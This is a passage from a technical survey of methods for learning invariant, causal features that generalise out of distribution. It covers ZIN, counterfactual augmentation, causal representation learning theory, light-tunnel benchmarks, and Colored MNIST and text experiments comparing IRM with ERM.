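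In one simulation, the invariant feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, while the spurious feature did so 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as Z, ZIN's accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. When the spurious feature's reliability fell only to 90% and the invariant feature was correct 80% of the time, accuracy dropped to 64.7% for ZIN and 65.3% for IRM, so even the correct split helps less when the environments are similar.

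They also tried three real datasets:

| Task and measure | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Smiling faces, accuracy in the worst test case | 48% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | 58% | 65% | 66% | not tested |

In the house-price experiment, the models trained on homes built up to 1950 and predicted prices for newer ones, with the year of construction as Z. The year can affect the price directly, which would break the first condition, but Lin and colleagues had normalised prices among houses built in the same year. ZIN's learned split did better than the manual split used for IRM, which had five environments of ten years each.

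Gender was the spurious feature in the face photographs, and IRM was given this information but ZIN was not. With one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN did no better than ERM, but it reached 63% with four annotations and 67% with seven. One of the seven was "high cheekbones", which smiling may make more visible, so the first condition may not hold exactly.

The land-cover models were trained on satellite data from outside Africa. The ZIN result in the table used latitude and longitude as Z. With climate variables as Z, accuracy was 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate being informative about land cover, which violates the first condition.

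### Other substitutes for a second environment

Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish IRM, which looks for unknown invariances, from techniques that enforce known ones, most commonly data augmentation. If a researcher knows that colour is irrelevant, randomly recolouring the training images makes colour useless as a predictor. Recolouring gives the right answer in world A but the wrong one in world B.

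Even a familiar symmetry may not hold for every label, since rotating a 6 by 180° turns it into a 9. In *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) therefore start from a list of possible symmetries, such as rotations, flips and swaps of colour channels, and enforce each one unless the training data contradict it. They assume that whoever collected the data varied the things that affect the label. If every photograph is upright, they count this as evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label.

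Their method is meant for variation that is missing from the training data. It would probably not remove the colour shortcut, because colour predicts the label in training, which looks like evidence against ignoring colour. Many shifts, such as the change from a pasture to a beach, are also not simple symmetries like rotations or swaps of colour channels.

A counterfactual edit changes only one aspect of an example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies such edits to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method finds the word pairs that best predict each label, then uses a language model to rewrite the first sentence of some examples so that the label changes. Each pair then appears with conflicting labels. This assumes that the selected pairs are spurious,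 but a pair may predict the label for a good reason.

The editor also has to know which features to leave unchanged. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that edits may not produce the desired invariance if the editor guesses the most likely context of each example. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language models to edit answers for training a reward model, which scores the quality of answers. Because an edit to one attribute can unintentionally change others, the method adds pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

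*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that human edits improved OOD performance on one language inference task only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. The edits did not help RoBERTa, a model pretrained on more text. Models trained on one type of edit generalised poorly to other types. A wider variety of edits helped even with the same amount of data.

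**A measured nuisance variable.** Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, need only one environment, but the researcher must name and measure a variable Z that should not affect predictions. They want f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. Nobody observes both versions of an input, so they derive conditions that ordinary data can test:

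- If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. An example is predicting a film's star rating from a review, with genre as Z.
- If the text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall. An example is predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful, with its sentiment as Z.

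A penalty on the difference between the relevant distributions enforces either condition. Choosing the wrong condition can do harm, as in a test on clothing reviews where the label caused the text and the penalty meant for the other case made predictions more sensitive to changes in sentiment. The right penalty improved accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them and still depend on Z.

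*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) makes similar assumptions for images. It uses background labels during training and assumes that object and background are correlated but neither causes the other.

Metadata can also help when the causal relation itself varies. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, consider

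Y = X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

where c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. IRM keeps only X₁. If all three terms have variance 1, its squared error is 2. Grouping environments with the same c and applying IRM within each group brings X₂ back and reduces the error to 1. This requires several environments and metadata that show which of them belong together, and the researcher must also know which group the target belongs to.

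**A causal graph.** A selection diagram can settle the two-worlds example without further data. An S node on colour gives world A, where P(y | x₁) carries over to the target, and an S node on shape gives world B, where P(y | x₂) carries over. The researcher has to justify the choice by knowing how the images and labels were produced, because the training data fit both diagrams equally well.

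## Recovering causal variables from raw observations

In the two-worlds example, a researcher could put an S node on colour because colour was already a variable in the model. If photographs from two countries differ only in their backgrounds, the selection diagram should have an arrow from S to "background", but the data contain only pixels. A diagram with an S node on every pixel would be correct but useless, because it would not show that only the background differs.

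Subset tests such as ICP also fail on raw pixels. The same pixel can show a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so no small set of pixels is likely to have a stable relation to the label. The set of all pixels may pass the test, but it includes the background.

Causal representation learning tries to learn the missing causal variables from raw data such as images. Schölkopf and colleagues, who set out the programme in 2021, describe a network with three parts. An encoder compresses the image into a few noise terms, learned structural equations turn these into causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. Training the network to reproduce its images does not determine the variables, because infinitely many choices of variables reproduce the images equally well. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore suggest further requirements, such as sparse mechanism shifts,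 in which a change in distribution alters only a few causal mechanisms.

Recovering causal variables requires more than finding a compact summary of the observations. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), changing one learned factor should correspond to changing one causal variable, with effects that follow the causal graph. The variables need not be statistically independent. Forks and knives usually appear together, but a good representation would keep them separate, because someone can take away the fork and leave the knife.

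### Why one distribution is not enough

The simplest example has two latent variables, Z₁ and Z₂, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Two sensors record a mixture of them:

- X₁ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2
- X₂ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. X₁ and X₂ also have variance 1 and covariance 0, so they have the same joint distribution as Z₁ and Z₂. On a graph, the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so even unlimited data could not show which axes are the original ones.

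In a second environment, Z₁ has variance 4 and Z₂ still has variance 1. Both sensors then have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The cloud is now an ellipse whose axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are the directions in which Z₁ and Z₂ move the data, and the eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are their variances. Only the order and signs of the latent variables remain unknown. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would have grown but stayed round, and the second environment would not have revealed these directions.

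With linear mixing, one environment can be enough to recover the latent variables if they are not normal. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square, and rotating them tilts the square, so the rotation can be detected from the data. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this non-normality.

That solution fails when the mixing is nonlinear. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets of variables with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one. For the uniform square, we could transform each variable to be normally distributed, rotate the pair, and reverse the transformation.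 The points still fill the square evenly, but each coordinate now mixes both original variables. A different mixing function can produce the same images from these new variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999.

The theorem covers arbitrary mixing functions, but real images might have structure that makes the problem easier. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate latent factors without labels. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and good models seemed impossible to identify without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that better separation reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

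### One intervention for each latent variable

A second environment solved the rotation example partly because the latent variables were known to be independent. If one may cause the other, more environments are necessary. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give two models that illustrate the problem, with all noise terms of variance 1:

- Model A: Z₂ affects Z₁ through Z₁ := −Z₂ + noise. The sensors record X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.
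- Model B: Z₁ and Z₂ are independent. The sensors record X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂.

In both models, the sensors have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16. If a second environment reduces the variance of Z₂ to ¼, both models predict variances 8 and 6.25 and covariance −7. The data therefore cannot show whether Z₂ affects Z₁.

An intervention on Z₁ can distinguish Model A from Model B. Suppose a third environment sets Z₁ at random, independently of Z₂ and with variance 1. Model A then predicts variances of 8 and 5 and a covariance of −6. Changing the variance of either latent variable in Model B cannot produce these values.

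A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from all its causes. Squires and colleagues prove that when both the latent model and the mixing are linear, researchers can recover the causal graph and the latent variables, up to the variables' order and scale, from one environment without interventions and one perfect intervention on each of the d latent variables. They do not need to know which variable each intervention changed. In the worst case, fewer than d single-variable interventions are not enough. When the causal variables are measured directly, the worst case requires d − 1 interventions, so linear mixing adds only one.

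The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. The inverse covariance matrix of the data is a sum with one term for each latent variable's equation, and an intervention on one variable replaces one term. The difference between the interventional and original matrices therefore has rank 1 if the intervened variable has no latent causes, and rank 2 otherwise. The algorithm first finds the variables without latent causes and removes the directions they account for. It then looks for differences with only one direction left, which belong to variables whose causes it has already found, and repeats this until it has found every variable.

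With one soft intervention per variable rather than a perfect one, the linear theorem guarantees only which variables are upstream of which. For example, if exposure, the illness Y and the thermometer reading X₂ were all latent, soft interventions could not distinguish X₂ from X₂ − ½Y. Both depend only on Y and noise, and a soft change to one variable's mechanism is a soft change to the other's. A perfect intervention on X₂ would distinguish them, because it would make X₂ independent of Y but leave X₂ − ½Y dependent on it.

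These theorems assume unlimited data, and the amount needed in practice can be large. Squires and colleagues fit their model to a dataset of 90,000 lung cancer cells and generated artificial data from the fitted model. Because the estimated effects were small, they tested the method on sample sizes from one million to 100 million, and it recovered the model.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to cases with more latent than observed variables. One perfect intervention per latent variable is still enough, but the noise must be non-Gaussian because covariances alone no longer determine the model.

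### Nonlinear mixing

Photographs are nonlinear mixtures of their causes. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any differentiable mixing function that maps different latent states to different observations. It still assumes that the latent variables follow a linear causal model with normally distributed noise.

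Their proof relies on ratios of probability densities. In the rotation example, the logarithm of the density in the second environment divided by the density in the first is

(3/8)·Z₁² − ln 2

A smooth distortion of the data stretches or compresses both densities by the same factor at each point, so it does not change their ratio. Given equal amounts of data from the two environments, the best classifier for guessing which environment an image came from has to compute this ratio, however the pixels encode Z₁. Learning to tell the environments apart therefore reveals the size of Z₁, even when the mixing function is unknown. Buchholz and colleagues' algorithm learns the latent variables from such comparisons.

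With one perfect intervention on each latent variable, the data again determine the graph and the variables up to order and scale. With soft interventions, the data determine at most which variables are upstream of which. What can be recovered also depends on the assumed latent model. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) reviews earlier results for nonlinear mixing that use two different perfect interventions per latent variable.

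### Fewer or less tidy environments

Two hospitals rarely differ by a perfect intervention on one variable. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the single-variable interventions with environments that differ in less restricted ways. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does the same for nonlinear mixing. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that far fewer environments can be enough if each changes several variables. All these methods need data already sorted by environment.

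| Result | Mixing | Latent causal model | Environments | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | d perfect interventions and one environment without any | Graph, and variables up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear, normal noise | The same | The same |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | About log d interventions on several variables each, and one environment without any | The same |
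| Chen and colleagues | Linear | Linear, non-normal noise | At least d, sufficiently varied | Graph, and variables mixed with some of their direct causes |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, additive normal noise | Many, sufficiently varied | The same as for Chen and colleagues |

Lee and colleagues require that for any two latent variables, some environment changes the first but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first. Nine interventional environments can satisfy this condition for 100 variables, because there are 126 ways to choose four environments out of nine, so each variable can change in a different set of four. The lower bound of d interventions applies when each intervention changes one variable, so it is consistent with this result.

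Lee and colleagues also prove explicit error bounds for finite samples, which most earlier theorems lack. But they assume that the sensors add no noise and that interventions fix their targets at a constant value. They also need observations of each environment under two noise settings, and the ratio of a variable's noise variances under the two settings must differ from variable to variable.

Under the last two results, a recovered variable may be mixed with its "surrounding parents", which are direct causes of the variable that also directly cause everything it directly causes. In the chain of exposure, illness and thermometer reading, exposure has no causes, and illness has no surrounding parent because exposure does not directly affect the reading. The data therefore determine both up to a change of scale. The reading has no effects, so illness counts as its surrounding parent, and the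 recovered reading may have some illness mixed into it.

Ng and colleagues allow environments to differ by soft changes to several unknown variables at once, which is much more realistic than requiring clean interventions. But the changes must be varied enough. The first of their two conditions requires 2n + m + 1 environments, where n is the number of latent variables and m is the number of pairs that stay dependent once all the others are known. For a chain of ten variables, this is 30 environments, and the second condition requires more.

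Most of this theory also assumes that the mechanism of every latent variable changes somewhere in the data. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) observes that real experiments on cells rarely satisfy this assumption. Photographs taken in different countries probably don't satisfy it either.

### Tests on real systems

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated to fit their own assumptions. Real data rarely allow a proper test because nobody knows the true latent variables. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) avoids both problems by using a light tunnel, one of two devices described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A lamp shines through two rotating polarisers onto a camera and several light sensors. The experimenter controls five inputs: the brightness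 of the lamp's red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The task is to recover these inputs from the images and sensor readings.

This should be an easy case. Brightness affects the pixels almost linearly until the image is overexposed, and the polarisers dim the light by a simple physical law. The images also contain enough information, since an ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five inputs. Gamella and colleagues chose how the inputs depended on one another, so they could satisfy each method's assumptions about the latent variables. The only part they didn't control was how the inputs produced the measurements. For comparison, they built a simulator that produced similar data without noise.

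They tested three kinds of method:

- **Contrastive learning.** This was Buchholz and colleagues' method, trained on 10,000 images from each of six environments. Its score for recovering the inputs, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. The estimated graph had an average of 2 wrong edges on simulated images and 7.6 on real ones, out of at most 10 for a graph with five variables. On real images, each of the five training runs gave a very different graph.
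- **Multiview learning.** This method looks for the inputs that two kinds of measurement share. From images and light sensors it recovered the colours of the lamp. From images and angle sensors it failed to recover the polariser angles, even though the angle sensors measured them almost perfectly.
- **Learning from sequences.** A method called CITRIS received a series of observations and was told which input the experimenter had changed at each step. It failed on both real and simulated data. The latent variables assigned to an input explained about 10% of its variation on average.

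The contrastive method probably failed because of noise. Its theory can accommodate noise added independently to each measurement, but the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the polarisers change how much the flicker affects the camera. The other two methods did about as badly on noise-free data, so sensor noise cannot be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over settings and consulted the inventors of two of the methods, but could not rule out poor network designs or too little data. A method that fails this test is unlikely to succeed on ordinary photographs, though passing it does not guarantee success.

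*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) evaluates invariance methods using the same tunnel's known causal graph and its sensor readings, which are already named variables. This avoids the problem of finding the variables.

Even the good score on simulated images needs some caution, because it was a mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages their correlations. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show that this measure can be as high as 0.97 for a representation that mixes the true variables, if those variables are strongly correlated. For example, if two variables have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, their sum has a correlation of 0.97 with each of them but does not separate them. The inputs in the light tunnel were causally related, and so correlated, which could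 have raised the score, although Gamella and colleagues also checked the estimated graph.

Rendered images allow tests on more complicated scenes whose causal variables and relationships are known. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames for such tests. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovered the exact causal graph of four yes-or-no variables from 10,000 images of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels.

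*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by giving its system numerical labels for every variable during training, so that it only had to learn the graph and the equations. The system also intervened in the simulators. In one controlled domino test, interventions were enough to recover the whole graph, while the same number of extra passive observations left six edges without a direction. Even with labelled variables, the estimated graph was exactly right in only two of eight tests and had between four and nine wrong edges in the others.

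### How much prediction requires

A classifier may not need every causal variable. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that full recovery "may often be unreasonable" and suggest separating only what the task requires, for example an object's own properties from its pose and lighting. If Z₁ and Z₂ are stable and Z₃ is not, the representation only needs to avoid mixing Z₃ with the other two. It can rotate Z₁ and Z₂ into each other, because a flexible classifier can undo the rotation.

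This weaker goal can require much less data. ISR-Cov, for example, could work with two environments because it did not have to separate individual features within the invariant and spurious groups. But even the weaker goal can be hard to reach. The multiview method also aims only to isolate a block of shared variables, and in the light tunnel it did so for only one of the three pairs of measurements.

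With only soft interventions, a method may recover causal variables only "up to their ancestors", meaning that each recovered variable can include some of its causes but none of its effects. This is enough for some prediction problems but not for others. Suppose the season affects an animal's coat, and the relation between season and species differs between environments. The recovered coat variable may include some of the season, so a classifier that uses it can still pick up the unstable relation. The recovered season variable would not include any of the coat.

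Separating stable from unstable parts also commits the researcher to one kind of change. A block of features that is stable when a hospital replaces its cameras may not be when the disease becomes more common. With separate variables, the researcher could move the S node and derive a new predictor, but a single block would have to be learned again from environments that differ in the new way.

Sometimes there is no unique set of variables to recover. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage. The four quantities can therefore vary in only two independent ways, so a representation with just temperature and current contains the same information as one with all four. Which representation is better depends on its use and cannot be determined from the data.

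Some predictions about new environments need no latent variables at all. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, treat recovering latent variables and predicting unseen environments as separate questions, and use the logarithms of density ratios to study both. In their main example, each environment multiplies the density of the latent variables by an exponential factor. Suppose the environments are drug treatments, and the exponents for two drugs add up when a patient takes both. Then

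P(x | both drugs) ∝ P(x | drug 1) · P(x | drug 2) / P(x | neither)

The mixing function cancels out, as it did in the rotation example, so this formula applies to the raw measurements x. It gives the distribution for a combination nobody has tried, without identifying any latent variables. But it assumes that the exponents add, which cannot be tested with data on the separate drugs.

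## Controlled experiments with planted spurious features

In most real datasets nobody knows for certain which features are stable, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them. Researchers therefore plant a spurious feature in the training data and reverse its relation to the label in the test environment. These experiments can show that a method discards a known shortcut whose strength varies in training, but not how often real shifts take this form.

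### Regressions with scrambled inputs

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on an enlarged version of the chain X₁ → Y → X₂. X₁ and X₂ each became a group of ten variables, so a correct rule gives the right weights to the ten causes and zero to the ten effects. Three choices produced eight versions of the problem:

- The inputs are either the variables themselves or a scrambled version, in which a rotation mixes all 20 together.
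- A hidden variable either influences the causes, the outcome and the effects, or is absent.
- Either the noise in Y or the noise in X₂ differs between environments.

IRMv1 came closest to the correct weights in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP gave little weight to the effects, but it also rejected most of the causes. Only the version with unscrambled inputs, no hidden variable and constant noise in Y satisfies ICP's assumptions, so the comparison put ICP at a disadvantage.

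### Colored MNIST

The best-known test is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues make each example from a handwritten digit in three steps:

1. Label the image 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit green for label 0 and red for label 1, but use the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

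The flipped labels make the task hard for ERM. Shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time, while colour agrees with it 85% on average in training. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right almost twice as often as shape. The best rule for the training data therefore uses only colour, and it would score 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
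|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's test accuracy was about 6 points below that of the model that sees no colour, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. Its predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially at the extremes of its output. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few examples fell there to detect small differences between the environments.

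They also point out that an older approach, which matches each label's feature distribution across environments, could in principle do equally well here because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

### Changing the design

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the design of Colored MNIST, starting with the gap between the two training environments' rates of wrong colours. They kept the average rate at 20%. IRMv1 beat ERM with any gap and did better than guessing once the gap reached 5 percentage points. As the gap grew, its accuracy approached the 70.6% of a model given no colour information.

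Adding environments did not improve IRMv1's score on Colored MNIST. With rates of wrong colours spread between 10% and 30%, it scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three and 68.4% with ten. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem, because Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature. Real photographs may need many more environments.

Choe and colleagues also varied the relation between shape and label by flipping more labels in one environment than in the other. When the flip rates differed by 5 percentage points, IRMv1 still scored 70.4%. At 10 points, shape's relation to the label varied as much as colour's, and accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger differences, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour. It seems to rely on whichever feature has the more stable relation to the label, even if that feature is spurious.

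Other changes reduced or removed IRMv1's advantage:

| Version of Colored MNIST | ERM | IRMv1 | Model without colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, standard design | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Shape predicts the label better than colour | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No flipped labels | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| Five classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

Without flipped labels, ERM did slightly better than IRMv1, even though IRMv1 trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. People label most photographs fairly reliably, so the standard design, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong, is unusually favourable to IRM.

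IRM's performance also depends on how the spurious feature is related to the label. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can perform much worse when the two are very strongly correlated. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a model that did not use colour worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label in both environments, so comparing the environments could not have shown that colour was spurious.

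*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows that, under covariate shift, IRM and ERM reach the same solution given unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to approach it.

### Sensitivity to the penalty and the starting point

IRMv1 needs careful tuning even on Colored MNIST. An independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached a test accuracy above 60%, but training was unstable and depended on the random seed. If the penalty was too heavy, the network gave the same output for every image and accuracy stayed at 50%. If it was too light, the network learned colour, as with ERM, and accuracy was about 10%. Starting with no penalty and adding it later helped most. Choe and colleagues did much the same, setting the penalty weight to 1 for the first 100 training steps and to 10,000 for the other 400.

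Two of IRM's inventors later studied this dependence on the starting point. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine methods for OOD generalisation on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1 and V-REx. Starting from random weights, all nine failed at each of five penalty weights. Training with ERM first helped, but too much of it could lower the final accuracy by more than 20 points. The researchers chose the penalty weight and the stopping time using test accuracy, which favoured the methods.

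They then started six of the methods from a network that had already learned to use shape and ignore colour, with the largest penalty weight in their search. Accuracy still fell as training moved the network back towards using colour. The penalties were therefore too weak to preserve a correct solution, even at a strength that made training from scratch unreliable.

Their remedy is to prepare varied features before applying any penalty. They train a series of networks, each of which must do well on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then train one network to reproduce all their outputs. Starting from this network, V-REx scored 70.3%, compared with 53.1% from random weights and 69.3% after ordinary ERM training. IRMv1 scored 66.5%, below the 68.9% it reached after ERM training, but it scored 69.9% with a second version of the procedure.

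Even batch size affects which method looks best. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared seven variants of IRM on Colored MNIST in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* Earlier work had computed every update from all 50,000 training images. Using batches of about 1,000 instead raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst variants from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. Much of the apparent difference between the variants therefore came from how well each one trained.

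These figures are averages over 19 test environments, in which the share of wrong colours ranged from 5% to 95%. Testing only in the standard environment can be misleading, since the game version of IRM beat IRMv1 there but did worse when fewer than 40% of the colours were wrong. Across all 19, ERM's accuracy varied by 91 points, while IRMv1's varied by only 2 with small batches.

The same researchers also tested both methods on face photographs. The task was to detect smiling, and they controlled how often blond or dark hair went with a smile. ERM scored 72.4% and IRMv1 72.5%. On a set of artificially coloured objects, ERM scored 41.1% and IRMv1 64.4%.

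### When the penalty vanishes

An overparameterised network has more adjustable weights than training examples, and can often memorise the label of every example. IRMv1 then fails because it measures invariance on those same examples. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the average of prediction × (prediction − Y). If the network has memorised the labels, each prediction equals Y, so both the error and the penalty are zero whatever features the network uses. The V-REx penalty is also zero, because the error is zero in every environment and so does not vary.

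In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that, for linear regression with two environments, a model that uses all the features can bring the whole IRMv1 objective to zero if there are more features than training examples. If the spurious and pure-noise features together outnumber the examples, a model can do this without using any invariant features. Making the environments more diverse does not help, because the proof doesn't depend on how they differ.

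Their method, Sparse IRM, limits the number of non-zero weights throughout training, which leaves little room for memorising. For the linear model, they prove that it finds the invariant features if the limit equals the number of those features and there are enough examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also trained networks of different widths on 50,000 Colored MNIST images:

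| Units per hidden layer | 64 | 160 | 256 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9% | 20.2% | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 60.2% |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Model without colour | 72.6% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 74.5% |

IRMv1 got worse beyond a width of 160, while the other methods kept improving. With only 20,000 training images, its accuracy fell by 27 points between widths of 160 and 640. Limiting the weights isn't enough without the penalty, since ERM with the same limit never scored above 23.5%.

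Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict an image's colour from the features learned by the widest networks. The classifier was right 89% of the time with features from IRMv1 and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, with features from Sparse IRM.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Zhou and colleagues report that Sparse IRM raised accuracy on coloured objects from 72.5% to 87.4% with ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues used the same type of network on a similar task and measured 65.0% for Sparse IRM and 64.4% for IRMv1. They averaged over several test environments, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

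### Shortcuts in text

Choe and colleagues also planted a shortcut in sentences from film reviews. Positive sentences usually ended with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark, with the same error rates as the colours in Colored MNIST. In the test environment, ERM scored 30.4%. IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as a model trained without the planted punctuation.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the origin of a shortcut matters. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

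- **An effect of the label.** They inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment.
- **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% and 10% of the time in training, and always in the test environment.
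- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but dropped examples so that an existing property, such as the length of a text, matched the label 70% or 90% of the time in training and never in the test environment.

The tasks were to predict whether readers had found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belonged to, and whether a plot description came from a thriller or a romance. Test accuracies for ERM and IRM were:

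| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 12% and 67% | 42% and 80% | 15% and 73% |
| Hidden common cause | 50% and 64% | 24% and 70% | 62% and 69% |
| Selection | 54% and 72% | 76% and 84% | 21% and 70% |

IRM did better than ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower than ERM on data with the same shortcut as in training. It worked even for film genres, where the label causes the input, though Grunenwald and colleagues ruled out label shift by keeping the classes balanced.

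The evidence for IRM is weakest when the shortcut comes from a hidden common cause. In a separate comparison of four penalty weights and four rates of label noise, ERM had the higher average accuracy in every case with this kind of shortcut, although the paper describes IRM as consistently ahead. The comparison also supports what Choe and colleagues found about label noise. On news topics with an inserted word and no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7%, while IRM scored 73.3% at the penalty weight used in the main tests.

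Two further tests used less artificial shortcuts. The first was to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female, from short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched this pattern 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped 25% of the training labels. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. IRM was more accurate than ERM on every pair, but it reached only 47% for attorneys and paralegals, which is worse than guessing.

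The second test put actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually marking a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. ERM's accuracy was 87% when the name matched the review and 57% when it was misleading. IRM, with a penalty weight of 100, scored 73% and 67%. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%, and IRM did 5 points better on positive reviews when they contained the misleading name, so it had overcorrected on positive reviews while still relying on the names in negative ones.

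The linear classifier had only 768 weights per output and at least 70,000 training examples in the three main tasks, so it had little capacity to memorise labels. Training the whole language model could bring back the problem of the vanishing penalty, but Grunenwald and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing settings without the test data

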